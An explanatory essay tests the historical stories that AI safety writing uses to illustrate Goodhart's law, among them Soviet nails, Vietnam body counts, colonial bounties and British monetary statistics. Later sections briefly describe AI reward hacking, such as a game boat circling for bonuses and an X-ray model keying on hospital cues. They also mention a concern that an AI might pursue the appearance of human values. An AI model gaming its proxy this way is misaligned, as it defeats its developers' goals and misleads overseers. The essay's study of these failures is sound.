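# Cold War measurement stories in AI writing on Goodhart's law, checked against the record

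## Goodhart's law and what a historical case must show to support it

Goodhart's law is the claim that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Most people know it as the shorter claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The name comes from Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England on monetary policy. Writers on management, education, health care and computer science have since adopted it.

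Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep AI systems from doing harm, care about Goodhart's law because developers train these systems by scoring them. Developers rarely have a score for exactly what they want, so the system learns to raise a stand-in, sometimes in ways nobody wanted. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue that the importance of such failures depends on how much power goes into raising the stand-in, and that AI makes them especially critical because it adds to that power.

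Writers on AI often explain Goodhart's law with stories from the Cold War. In the usual versions, Soviet factories made a few gigantic nails because planners set output targets in tons, and American officers in Vietnam chased or inflated counts of enemy dead. Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, is said to have trusted numbers and ignored whatever he could not count. In another story, an army trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to find tanks in photographs, but it learned to recognise the weather instead. Whether any of these stories supports Goodhart's law depends on exactly what the law claims.

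### Goal, proxy, target and optimization pressure

In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) gives a classroom example. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks. Students are then likely to ask questions that get in the way of learning.

The goal is what the person setting a measure wants, which here is learning. Learning is hard to observe from week to week, so the teacher counts questions. The count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. While the teacher keeps the count in a private notebook, it is only a proxy. The announcement makes it a target, because people who can change the count are from then on rewarded or punished based on it.

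Optimization pressure is the effort put into raising the proxy, as when students prepare questions the night before or split one question into three. In machine learning, this effort comes from a training process that repeatedly adjusts a program to raise its score. Selection is also a form of pressure. Manheim notes that a college that admits applicants with high grades may end up with students who care more about grades than about learning, even if no student changes their behaviour.

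### Three wordings and three claims

In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984, first issued in 1975), Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it ...". Radix UK's *Big data* quotes a later interview in which he regretted being better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for his academic articles.

Goodhart's sentence concerns a relation between quantities. An official sees that two things have moved together, changes one in the hope of changing the other, and finds that they no longer move together. Nobody has to cheat, and nothing has to get worse except the official's ability to predict and steer. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds a condition that popular versions leave out. The law is about regularities that are real, not flukes in the data, but that depend heavily on the institutions in place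 when the data were collected.

The wording that most people quote as Goodhart's own comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'*, a paper about the auditing of British universities, Strathern (1997) wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was following Hoskin (1996), who had already given the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*. On a short web page about the law's history, the Cambridge mathematician Michael McIntyre (2000) remarked that Strathern had restated Goodhart "more succinctly and more generally".

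The more general wording replaces Goodhart's relation between quantities with a single measure and drops his "tend to". Strathern's own illustration was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes less well between students the more everybody expects to get one. A degree class can lose its value as a measure even if students learn as much as before.

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, reached his version independently. He presented it at a conference in Hungary in May 1974 and published it as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He wrote, "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ..." (reprinted in Campbell 2011), and added that the indicator also becomes more likely to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell called these "pessimistic laws", one about the corruption of the indicator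 and the other about the corruption of the activity it measures.

Goodhart made a claim about prediction and control, Strathern about the quality of a measure, and Campbell about both the measure and the damage its use does to the work. Campbell's claim is also a matter of degree, since more use brings more corruption, whereas Strathern's is all or nothing. These differences affect what counts as evidence. If officials falsify a statistic because their careers depend on it, that supports Strathern's claim and half of Campbell's. The other half requires proof that the work itself got worse. A measure that stays accurate under heavy use is a counterexample to Strathern's sentence, read literally, but not to Goodhart's more cautious one. Campbell thought the American cost-of-living index seemed fairly immune to distortion.

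### The Goodhart effect and its four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant complain that people have used the term so broadly that its meaning is perhaps ambiguous, and they offer a definition narrow enough to test. They say a Goodhart effect occurs when "optimization causes a collapse of the statistical relationship" between a goal and its proxy.

In their model, a regulator (whoever is in charge) chooses among possible states of the world. Each state *s* has a true value *G(s)*, which the regulator lacks the information to act on directly, and a proxy value *M(s)*, which the regulator can act on. The regulator picks a threshold *c* and permits only states where *M(s)* is at least *c*. Raising *c* increases the selection pressure. The true value and the proxy can then diverge in four ways.

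Noise alone can produce the regressional variant. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, states with a very high proxy value tend to have both a high goal value and a large error in their favour. A university that admits the top scorers in an entrance exam gets able students and also some who had a lucky day. If ability and luck are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, an applicant who scores 20 points above average is expected to be only 10 points above average in ability. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect is unavoidable with an inexact measure. It is also mild, because the admitted students are still better than average, though by less than their scores suggest.

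The extremal variant appears when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. The regulator's model may have been a simplification that worked well enough for ordinary cases, or the world may behave differently past some point. For example, if wind gauges read too low beyond their design limit, an engineer who uses the readings to predict storm damage will make wrong predictions for the most violent storms.

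In the causal variant, the regulator's own action changes the connections that made the proxy informative. For example, a company that builds many windmills where it measured strong winds may slow the wind enough to invalidate its measurements.

In the adversarial variant, someone else has aims that differ from the regulator's. That person may exploit a measure they know the regulator will use, the case Manheim and Garrabrant place closest to Campbell's law. Or the regulator may offer an incentive, and people may earn it in a way the regulator did not foresee. The usual example is the story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. Manheim and Garrabrant twice mark this story as only supposedly historical.

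The nail factory and the body count would both be adversarial cases, since planners or generals were rewarding other people for a number. Neither would be evidence for the regressional effect, which occurs without anyone gaming the measure.

### False reporting and distorted action

People under pressure can raise a number in two different ways, which are easy to confuse when retelling historical cases. An invented example shows the difference.

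A town wants roads that do not damage cars. It counts the potholes each repair crew fills, because that is easy to do. A typical crew fills 40 a week, of which 10 are deep enough to break a wheel. The town then offers a bonus to any crew that fills 60 a week, and its records show three crews doing so.

| | Holes recorded | Holes filled | Deep holes filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crew before the bonus | 40 | 40 | 10 |
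| Crew that invents 20 entries | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Crew that fills only shallow holes | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Crew that works longer hours | 60 | 60 | 15 |

The crew that invents entries is reporting falsely, because it raises the recorded number without changing the thing counted. The roads are no worse than before, but the town no longer has an accurate record and has paid a bonus for work that wasn't done.

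The crew that seeks out shallow holes is practicing distorted action, which means changing what is done to raise the number at the expense of the goal. Its log is accurate, and an inspector who recounted would find all 60 repairs, but the deep holes stay open and more cars break down. Because a recount only exposes false reporting, the town would have to change the measure or take away the bonus to stop distorted action.

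The crew that works longer hours has done what the town hoped for. Pressure on a proxy sometimes works. But all three crews have the same 60 in the log, so nobody could identify this crew from it.

Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, describe the same difficulty in government accounts. When officials have no incentive to misreport a category of spending, the reported value is likely to match the true one. Once they gain from a higher figure, any rise in it mixes real growth in spending with changes in reporting, and figures from before and after the incentive are no longer comparable. Separating real growth from changes in reporting requires a second source that the incentive does not affect, which for the town might be the bills of local garages.

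Hood and Piotrowska also describe a grey area between honesty and fabrication, in which people exploit loose categories. For instance, some hospitals with waiting-time targets have blurred the distinction between admission to the emergency room and the start of treatment. If the patient waits as long as before, this practice should be classed with false reporting, even when nobody has lied or broken a rule.

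Campbell had drawn much the same distinction in the 1970s. He wrote that pressure on American police to raise the share of crimes they solved had produced "corruption of the indicator itself" and also corrupted the justice they administered.

### Four checks for a historical case

Manheim and Garrabrant's definition can be turned into a test for stories. A relation can only collapse if it held beforehand. Optimization has to be present, and it has to cause the collapse. Before any of that, the story has to be true. This gives four checks:

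1. Did the event happen?
2. Did the proxy track the goal before it became a target?
3. Did anyone put pressure on the proxy?
4. Did that pressure, and not an error already present, cause the failure?

A story that fails the first check can still help explain Goodhart's law, as a joke or a cartoon can, but it is useless as evidence. To pass, a story needs a place, a date and a document or witness close to the events. Ten authors who repeat one another count as one source, or as none if the first of them was guessing. A story can also pass in part, if something happened but on a smaller scale or for other reasons than in the retelling.

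The second check is whether the measure was ever reliably related to the goal. Goodhart's "collapse" and Strathern's "ceases" both imply a relation that used to hold, and Steele's condition excludes accidental correlations. Some measures fail this check from the start. Manheim mentions nutrition studies that rely on people's inaccurate reports of what they eat, and the old habit of tracking total fat intake, which combines harmful trans fats with polyunsaturated fats that seem beneficial. These numbers could mislead people even if nobody tried to raise or lower them. Manheim lists such measures among the sources of Goodhart failures, but under the stricter 2018 definition they count only if optimization then makes a working relation collapse.

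He adds that the goal itself may be incoherent. People want schools to prepare pupils for jobs, make them curious and turn them into informed citizens. These aims can conflict, so no single number could have tracked all of them in the first place.

Some measures are targets from the start, so there is no earlier period to compare against. Hood and Piotrowska observe that the law can still apply if the strength of the incentive changes later. The second check is then whether the proxy tracked the goal better when the incentive was weaker.

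The third check is whether somebody had a reason to raise the number and a means of doing so. Promotions, bonuses and the fear of dismissal are typical reasons. A minister who trusts a misleading statistic has made a mistake, perhaps a disastrous one. But if the minister didn't use the figure to reward people or to choose between courses of action, there was no pressure on it, and the mistake is not an instance of Goodhart's law.

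The fourth check is the hardest, because a failure that happens under a target is easily mistaken for one that the target caused. It helps to ask what would have happened if the same measure had been used without selection or reward. The entrance exam passes this test. Luck was always in the scores, but good and bad luck cancel out across all the applicants, and the university admits a disproportionately lucky group only because it picks the top scorers. An error does not pass if it would have misled everyone just as badly without any selection or reward. Real failures may have both kinds of cause, and then a historian has to estimate how much of the damage each one did.

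A story can pass the first three checks and still fail this one. Suppose that in the years before the pothole bonus, the number of holes filled per crew rose from 30 to 40 a week, while drivers' claims for damaged cars fell from 50 to 40 a month. After the town introduces the bonus, the count rises to 60 and claims rise to 70. The events are real, the count used to follow the goal, and the bonus gave the crews a strong reason to raise the count. Most people who heard only this would blame the bonus.

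Now suppose an auditor looks into the claims and finds that the crews recorded their work honestly and that one hole in four was still a deep one. Claims from streets in the town's road register had fallen to 25 a month. The other 45 came from a bypass that heavy lorries had started using after a bridge closed. The register had never included the bypass, even before the bonus was introduced. Without the bonus, the town would still have had those 45 claims, and probably more than 25 from the other streets, because the crews would have filled fewer holes.

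## Which Cold War stories AI safety writing tells, and where it found them

Cold War stories are rarer in AI safety writing than you might expect given their fame. The nail factory appears in online discussion, and the Vietnam body count appears mostly in blogs and management writing. Papers and textbooks on AI more often explain Goodhart's law with school tests, basketball players, or bounties that colonial governments paid for dead animals.

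### The nail factory on an internet forum

In 2010, a contributor to LessWrong, an internet forum where much of the early discussion of AI safety took place, called Soviet nail factories the most famous examples of Goodhart's law. In this version, factories with a target for the number of nails made many tiny, useless ones, and factories with a target for weight made a few giant ones. The contributor added that number and weight had both been good guides before central planning. This claim would, if true, satisfy the second check, but the contributor named no factory, year or document.

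One person who replied called the story a joke and added a third part, in which planners reward the value of the nails and a factory makes them of solid gold. Another thought the stories were true but misleading about how efficient the Soviet economy was. The contributor who had started the discussion was looking for a remedy, and he most liked a proposal to give an AI a complete map of human morality, so that nobody would need a proxy.

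The forum's own reference entry, LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law*, explains the law in the abstract, with a powerful AI that optimizes a proxy.

Manheim evidently knew the forum version, because he commented on it. He linked to Ribbonfarm's *Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals* (2016), an essay arguing that metrics cannot make up for goals an organisation has failed to specify. Its example is a person who uses Twitter without quite knowing why.

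### Examples in papers and textbooks

Manheim and Garrabrant's joint paper contains no Cold War episode, and its only historical story is the cobra bounty. Manheim begins his own paper on metrics with basketball, school grades and diet. He writes that height correlates with skill at basketball, but that the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about AI agents that are part of the world they act on, uses the same example, with a team that drafts players on height alone.

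Test scores are the other common example. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a cautious design called Scientist AI, explains that scores become a worse measure of ability the more people "teach to the test". The paper compares this to overfitting, in which a program does well on the examples it trained on but worse on new ones.

These examples suit the authors' purpose better than a war story would. A story about lying officers or crafty factory managers could leave readers thinking that honest people would have solved the problem. A researcher who worries about a training process needs a case in which nobody cheats, because the process has no motive to cheat. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) draw the same conclusion from machine learning research, that a proxy can fail under optimization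 even if no one intends to game it.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* illustrates Goodhart's law with an invented calculation. Neth supposes that people value happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, equally, so the true value of a situation is *x + y*, but they can measure only happiness. Resources are limited, so 2^*x* + 2^*y* can be at most 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero.

The best result has happiness and beauty both at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.6. Someone who maximizes happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. For a society that began with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but for one that began with 2 of each, it rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Neth uses this to show that maximizing a proxy does harm only under certain conditions. A reader can check every step of this argument, whereas the nail factory story is useful as evidence only if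 the factory existed.

Neth also quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for general readers. Russell used three clearly fictional stories, the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, to explain the danger of leaving things out of an AI's objective.

*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) draws on Soviet planning but doesn't use the story about nails. From a 2006 study of English health care by Bevan and Hood, it takes three kinds of gaming that Soviet production targets produced: managers avoided beating a target by much, results crowded around the target, and factories met targets by sacrificing things that nobody measured.

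This AI paper thus took its evidence about Soviet industry from work on British hospitals, and it gives the hospitals more space. When waiting times in emergency departments became a target, some hospitals cancelled operations to move staff there. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen in under four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had been. Thomas and Uminsky conclude that AI developers should use several metrics, combine them with people's accounts of their experience, and involve the people a system will affect most.

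### Vietnam in papers and in blogs

John and colleagues, whose fields include neuroscience, economics and biology, give the Vietnam body count one row in a table of about two dozen examples. They list victory as the goal, the body count as the proxy, and soldiers as the people who respond to it. They file the case under "McNamara fallacy" and cite a 1972 text by Yankelovich. They argue that an imperfect proxy tends to drift from its goal in any system that rewards or selects by it, including brains and mating peacocks, and this argument does not depend on the Vietnam example.

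They also describe the McNamara fallacy as soldiers gaming an incentive, which is not what other authors mean by it. *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine-learning systems in materials science* (2025) uses the term for measuring whatever is easy to measure and ending up treating everything else as unimportant or non-existent, which can happen without anyone gaming the measure. Many benchmarks, for example, consist only of multiple-choice questions because these are easy to score. A model may then score very well while predicting materials that nobody could make.

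McNamara's name has become a technical term that a computer scientist can pick up without learning anything about the war. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of how people evaluate AI, cites *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, a 2020 article by Jannach and Bauer on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products.

The full story does appear in *Industry-academia research collaboration and knowledge co-creation* (2022), which is about joint projects between universities and companies, not AI safety. In its version, McNamara ruthlessly optimized efficiency, costs and quality at the Ford Motor Company, then took the same approach to Vietnam, where he measured success by body count. The paper applies the lesson to funding bodies that judge research by counting publications and citations.

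Blogs for general readers tell the Vietnam story in much the same way. Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* includes McNamara and the war in a list of inappropriate metrics. From Lira's *Goodhart's Law* describes an institution so committed to measurement "that the measurements became the war". Missing Chapters moves from McNamara's success at Ford to his search for a number that would show whether America was winning, then writes, "He chose body count." These few texts cannot establish how common the story is, but they suggest that it appears more in blogs and management writing than in technical work on AI. In the story, McNamara succeeds at Ford and fails in Vietnam by doing the same thing, which is more useful to an essayist than to someone defining a statistical effect.

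One machine-learning paper, *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (2023), analyzes in detail data from the Hamlet Evaluation System, which American officials used to grade security in the South Vietnamese countryside during the war. The 1969 version combined 169 indicators into 20 scores, and those into a single grade from 1 to 5, which air force commanders considered when choosing targets. The researchers ask whether they could have improved the grades with the data available at the time, whereas the bloggers use wartime measures to warn about measurement.

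### Cobras in India and rats in Hanoi

In both bounty stories, a colonial government pays for proof of dead animals, and its subjects find ways to produce that proof while leaving more animals alive.

Manheim and Garrabrant cite *Der Kobra-Effekt* for the cobra story, as do John and colleagues. Horst Siebert published this book on economic policy in German in 2001, more than fifty years after British rule in India ended. In some versions of the story the British pay for dead snakes and in others for skins, and the setting is sometimes Delhi and sometimes just colonial India. The AI authors who tell it give no year, no official's name and no colonial document, so it fails the first check as they present it.

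Synthesis AI's *AI Safety II*, a long blog post on Goodhart's law, tells the cobra story and then says it appears to be exaggerated. The post accepts that a bounty existed but says the historical evidence is much less clear than the story. Its author wonders why people keep using the cobras when equally good stories are well documented, and notes that even a short Google DeepMind course includes the cobras, though as a fable. He recommends the rats of Hanoi instead.

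AI authors who cite a source for the Hanoi rat story usually cite a 2003 article by Michael Vann, a historian who did research in the colonial archives. John and colleagues open their paper with a summary of it. In the spring of 1902, French officials in Hanoi feared bubonic plague and offered rat catchers a reward for each corpse. The number of corpses soared, but the rats underground seemed as numerous as before. When the heaps of bodies became a nuisance, the officials began paying for tails instead, and offered everyone in the city one cent per tail. Soon people saw live rats without tails, perhaps spared so they could breed, and some residents were farming rats. When the city ended the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

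This story has a place, a date and archival evidence, but it is more complicated than its retellings. The hunt seems to have been failing while the city still paid for whole corpses, which at least proved that rats had died. Rats may have bred so well in the new French sewers that hunting would have failed however the city counted kills. In that case, paying for tails made a failing campaign worse, and the fourth check gives a mixed result.

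Short versions of the rat story leave out parts of it. AI Safety Book, the website for a textbook by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, describes people cutting off tails and the rat population growing as a result, but omits the earlier payment for corpses and the release of rats at the end. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) cites Vann and includes the catchers releasing tailless rats to breed. The paper concludes that optimizing for a measure, even weakly, makes missing the real target more likely. The concern is that a future AI with general abilities might pursue the appearance of sharing human values instead of the values themselves.

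The story about Vietnam that these AI safety writers tell most often took place in 1902, under French rule, and has no connection with the Cold War.

### How the stories travelled

AI safety writing could plausibly have picked up stories about bad incentives from Steven Kerr's 1975 essay *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, a classic of management writing. Neth cites it alongside Goodhart for the law, and John and colleagues cite it for the point that employees respond to what their employers reward, but neither takes a Cold War story from it. Kerr does write about Vietnam, but his example is the fixed tour of duty, which let American soldiers go home when their tours ended, whether or not they were winning the war.

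The historian Jerry Muller published *The Tyranny of Metrics* in 2018. Manheim takes from it the phrase "metric fixation" and the advice that sometimes the best solution is to measure nothing. John and colleagues cite it on how bureaucracies lose sight of their original goals. Here too, the AI authors used the book's arguments but not its historical episodes.

The LessWrong contributor who told the nail story in 2010 took his definition of Goodhart's law from Wikipedia, and Synthesis AI refers readers who want more examples to Wikipedia's page on perverse incentives. A writer can take a story from a page like that without reading the historian who found it, if there was one.

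Some authors also had professional ties to defence analysis, the field the war stories come from. Manheim took his doctorate at the graduate school of RAND, the research organisation whose analysts shaped McNamara's Pentagon. His paper on metrics draws on RAND work about decisions under deep uncertainty and the safety of self-driving cars. He was as well placed as anyone in this literature to pass on stories about defence analysis, but his examples are classrooms, basketball teams and diets.

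Meanwhile, defence analysts were borrowing animal stories. In September 2022 CNA, an American research organisation that works for the military, issued a 40-page report for analysts called *Goodhart's Law*. Its summary first illustrates the law with a story about British officials who paid for cobra skins, which it presents as fact. It then turns to defence and names body counts in Vietnam, the readiness rates of fighter aircraft and the Pentagon habit of spending money before it expires. The body counts are the best-known case in CNA's own field and are much better documented than the cobra story.

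CNA's analysis is more careful than its opening. It distinguishes measures of effectiveness, which capture the effect a commander wants, from measures of performance, which only correlate with that effect. Measures of effectiveness are hard to manipulate, but they are also hard to obtain and sometimes impossible to define, so analysts settle for measures of performance. CNA advises analysts to use data that the organisation being assessed did not produce, which is the remedy for false reporting.

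Several of its other recommendations resemble Manheim's earlier suggestions to keep metrics secret, choose them after the event, randomize them and imagine in advance how people might game them. CNA suggests collecting data secretly or after the activity, randomizing measures over time and having a team attack a proposed measure before anyone adopts it. CNA's analysts may have read the AI literature, or people who think about gaming may just arrive at the same defences.

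### Stories in the AI texts of 2026

Recent writers need historical examples less, because AI now provides its own. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) surveys systems that score well in ways their makers did not intend, and all its examples come from AI. One is a boat in a video game that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. Another is a program meant to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, which had learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common. The X-ray case resembles the story of the army network and the weather, except that Zech and colleagues published the study in a medical journal in 2018. Rogero wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Garrabrant also worked when he and Manheim described the cobras.

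Writers have also begun to put stories about Goodhart's law into material for training AI. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests whether training a model on synthetic documents can stop it from picking up wider bad behaviour when it learns to cheat for a higher score. The paper contains a passage, apparently one of these synthetic documents, written as a history of such cheating. It begins with Goodhart in 1975 and then covers English hospitals that met a four-hour limit on emergency waiting times by redefining what counted as waiting. The passage dates the limit to the late 1990s, but the health service regime that Thomas and Uminsky describe, which used the same four-hour measure, belongs to the 2000s.

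## The episodes from which Goodhart and Campbell drew their laws

Goodhart stated his law after British monetary statistics stopped matching what economists at the Bank of England expected. Campbell took most of his examples from American police departments, schools and offices, but he also cited Soviet factories and the Vietnam War.

### The British demand for money before 1971

The demand for money is the amount of money people and companies want to hold. It rises with incomes and prices, and falls when other assets, such as bonds, pay more interest. If this relation is stable, a central bank can calculate how far it must raise interest rates to slow the growth of money.

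The Bank's economists used two measures of money. Narrow money, M1, covered cash and the bank balances people use for payments. Broad money, M3, also included time deposits, which customers leave with a bank in return for interest.

In 1974 Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a research paper from the Bank, estimated the relation on data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971. In his model the amount of money people want, *M\**, depends on real income *Y*, the price level *P* and an interest rate *r*:

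ln *M\** = *a*₀ + *a*₁ ln *Y* + *a*₂ ln *P* + *a*₃ ln(1 + *r*)

The logarithms turn the first two effects into percentages, so *a*₁ is roughly the percentage by which the money people want to hold rises when income rises by 1%. Each quarter, they close only a fixed share of the gap between the money they have and the money they want.

Hacche estimated that holders of M3 made about 36% of any adjustment each quarter, and so some 83% within a year. A 1% rise in real income added about 0.16% to M3 in the same quarter and 0.45% in the long run. The equation's standard error, a measure of how far it typically missed, was just under 1%. The estimates were less solid than these figures suggest, because the margin of error on the income effect was wide enough to include zero. Even so, L. D. D. Price, who had done similar work at the Bank, concluded in March 1972 that such equations were accurate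 enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy".

### Competition and Credit Control

Until 1971 the authorities restrained credit by capping bank lending. The clearing banks, the big high-street banks, had also agreed to pay depositors two percentage points less than the Bank of England's own rate. Business drifted to smaller banks with fewer restrictions, and some of it left the banking system.

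In May 1971 the Bank set out a reform called Competition and Credit Control, which took effect by September. The Bank abandoned the lending ceilings and applied a single reserve requirement to all banks. The clearing banks gave up their agreement and began to bid for large deposits. They also began to issue certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for money left with a bank at interest, in their own names.

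From the third quarter of 1971 to the first quarter of 1974, M1 grew by about 20% and M3 by about 75%. Companies roughly doubled their holdings of M3.

Hacche used his pre-reform equations to forecast each of the ten quarters after the reform, entering the actual figures for income, prices, interest rates and the previous quarter's money holdings. M3 exceeded the forecast by more than twice the standard error in eight of the ten quarters. The M1 forecasts had errors that large in only two quarters. The largest error was for companies, which held over 11% more money than forecast in the third quarter of 1973.

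### Targeting or deregulation

Hacche blamed the reform. Banks that compete for deposits pay more interest on them, so people hold more money at any given income, and equations fitted to years without competition could not have captured this. The forecast errors support his explanation. Forecasts were best for M1, which contained no time deposits, and worst for companies, which held many of the large deposits that banks were now bidding for. Certificates of deposit held by the private sector rose from £420 million to £1,470 million in 15 months.

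Part of the growth in M3 came from companies borrowing money and depositing it again. At several points in 1972 and 1973, the most creditworthy companies could borrow from a bank at a lower interest rate than they could earn on a deposit. This borrowing raised M3 without paying for any new spending. The companies did it for profit and did not care about the Bank's statistics.

The economists Artis and Lewis argued instead that people still wanted as much money as the old equations implied, but that the supply had grown larger than that. Hacche objected that there was no such surplus in M1, and that companies holding unwanted money were unlikely to have kept borrowing so heavily. Adding the interest rate on certificates of deposit improved his own equations, but he concluded that it could not explain all the earlier errors.

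In 1967 Canada abolished its own bankers' agreement on interest rates and lifted various restrictions on banks. Hacche reports that over the next two years Canadian money departed from its past behaviour in a similar way, although Canada did not publish a monetary target until 1975.

Britain had no published target during the break either. West Germany began publishing targets in late 1974, and the British government announced its first in 1976, after Goodhart's remark. *The long road to 1981*, a history of British money supply targets drawing on official papers, finds that the authorities seemed to care little about any form of monetary control from the late 1960s to 1974. Ministers and senior officials began to take targets seriously only between 1975 and 1979, to placate the financial markets. In 1978 the Bank of England was still explaining its shift of emphasis towards measures of money,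 in its lecture *Reflections on the conduct of monetary policy*.

The Bank came closest to putting pressure on M3 itself in December 1973, when it announced a scheme to penalise banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. By the end of that month, M3 had already overshot Hacche's forecasts significantly in eight of nine quarters. His forecast for the next quarter was the most accurate of the ten, the opposite of what Strathern's sentence would lead a reader to expect, though one quarter is weak evidence.

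Goodhart remembered the episode differently. He later wrote that the oil shock, inflation and the property boom and bust could explain some of the trouble, but he found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures chosen as targets. He quoted Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada, who reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." Canada adopted its targets only in 1975, so Bouey must have been describing later events. M3, which Britain chose for its first targets, did break down much more badly than M1, but Hacche's explanation accounts for this without targeting.

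On the first two checks, the event is well documented, and the relation held before 1971, though more loosely than its users hoped. The case is weaker on the third. Officials did use the relation for control, in that they gave up ceilings and meant to influence money through interest rates. But Hacche describes the monetary totals in these years as indicators that helped officials form policy, and nobody was rewarded for raising or lowering them. On the fourth check, deregulation explains the failure better than pressure on the number does.

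The episode therefore supports Goodhart's own sentence only if a change in the system of control counts as "pressure". It fits Steele's condition well, since the relation depended on institutions that the reform removed. It also resembles the causal variant, in which a regulator's action changes the connections that made a measure informative. It is poor evidence for the popular version of the law, because the measure failed before it became a target.

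### Goodhart's return to the law

Nobody cheated in the British case, and AI researchers look for that in an example. But when Goodhart took up machine learning himself, he studied people who try to mislead the person measuring them.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) summarises a 2020 paper by Goodhart and the economist Christopher Hennessy. In that paper, a regulator trains a program to make predictions about people from their recorded characteristics. When the regulator later uses the program, people can alter those characteristics to get a more favourable decision. For example, a lender may find that past borrowers with several bank accounts usually repaid their loans. Once applicants know this, unreliable borrowers can open more accounts, which makes the number of accounts less informative.

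Hennessy and Goodhart wanted prediction methods that could withstand the Lucas critique, the American economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that relations estimated under one policy may fail under another because people adapt to the change. Manheim calls Goodhart's remark a precursor of this critique. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, applicants adapt to the prediction itself, which makes the model much closer to the law as most people understand it than the 1971 events that prompted the law, in which banks and depositors adapted to new banking rules.

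### Campbell's examples

Campbell said he took his evidence seriously, "although it is predominantly anecdotal". In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* he begins with Chicago, where people distrusted the election results despite elaborate precautions against fraud, but trusted the census, which had few such precautions. His explanation was that votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census.

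He then turns to police statistics and government offices. According to the sociologist Peter Blau, when an employment office judged staff by the number of cases they handled, they conducted hurried, ineffective interviews. When managers counted successful placements instead, staff concentrated on the people who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

After describing a school experiment in Texarkana, Campbell turns to the Cold War. He cites two American studies of Soviet industry on the harm done by output targets, illustrates it with the largest and smallest nails, and ends his list with the body count in Vietnam. The nail factory and the body count therefore both appear in the paper from which people quote Campbell's law. He also claims that weight and number were useful measures of factory output before planners made them targets, as the LessWrong contributor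 did 34 years later. It is less certain that Campbell already told these stories at the Hungarian conference in 1974, because the published text cites work from 1975 and he must have revised it.

### Police clearance rates

The clearance rate is the share of recorded crimes that the police count as solved. Campbell writes that some departments came under heavy pressure when it was low. His account of the consequences relies on Jerome Skolnick, a sociologist who observed police at work for a 1966 book.

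Suppose a department records 100 burglaries and solves 20 of them, a rate of 20%. If officers leave 20 of the unsolved complaints out of the records, the rate rises to 25% with no extra police work. This is false reporting, and Campbell notes that it is hard to detect because nobody else keeps a list of complaints.

Officers can also add to the number of solved cases. If a burglar they have caught admits to 15 other burglaries on the list, the rate rises from 20% to 35%. Skolnick found that the police rewarded these confessions with lighter punishment, so a burglar caught in the act could benefit from confessing to more crimes. He believed that many of these confessions were false. *The Effect of the Police on Crime*, a later study, confirms that departments may count admitted offences as cleared, and adds that clearance rates can differ for reasons unrelated to a criminal's chance of getting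 caught.

Here the pressure distorted action as well as records, since the sentences changed. Skolnick's account passes the first and third checks, and the mechanism is convincing on the fourth, because the confessions were valuable to the police only because they raised the rate. But Campbell doesn't identify an earlier period when the rate tracked good police work or give a figure for how often the bargain took place. As he presents it, the case shows that the practice existed but not how much damage it did.

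### Thefts worth 49 dollars in Washington

The best-measured case in Campbell's list is from Washington, D.C. As a presidential candidate in 1968, Richard Nixon proposed making the city a national laboratory for fighting crime. The number of police officers rose from 2,958 in mid-1968 to 5,100 in September 1970, and a drug treatment programme grew from 10 patients to over 2,300. In August 1969 the city got a new police chief, Jerry Wilson, who reportedly threatened to replace commanders who failed to reduce crime.

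The public judged progress by the FBI's Crime Index, a simple total of seven kinds of crime. It counted thefts only if the property was worth $50 or more. The Washington total rose from 49,360 in 1968 to 62,229 in 1969, then fell to 59,311 in 1970. In the first half of 1971 it was 25,876, down from 30,999 a year earlier.

Patrick Collins, a newspaper reporter, found thefts that police had valued at about $49 although insurers had paid the victims several hundred dollars more. The police replied that officers had always made mistakes in valuing stolen goods. Seidman and Couzens (1974), in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, saw that the dispute depended on whether undervaluation had increased, and they examined the monthly totals to try to find out.

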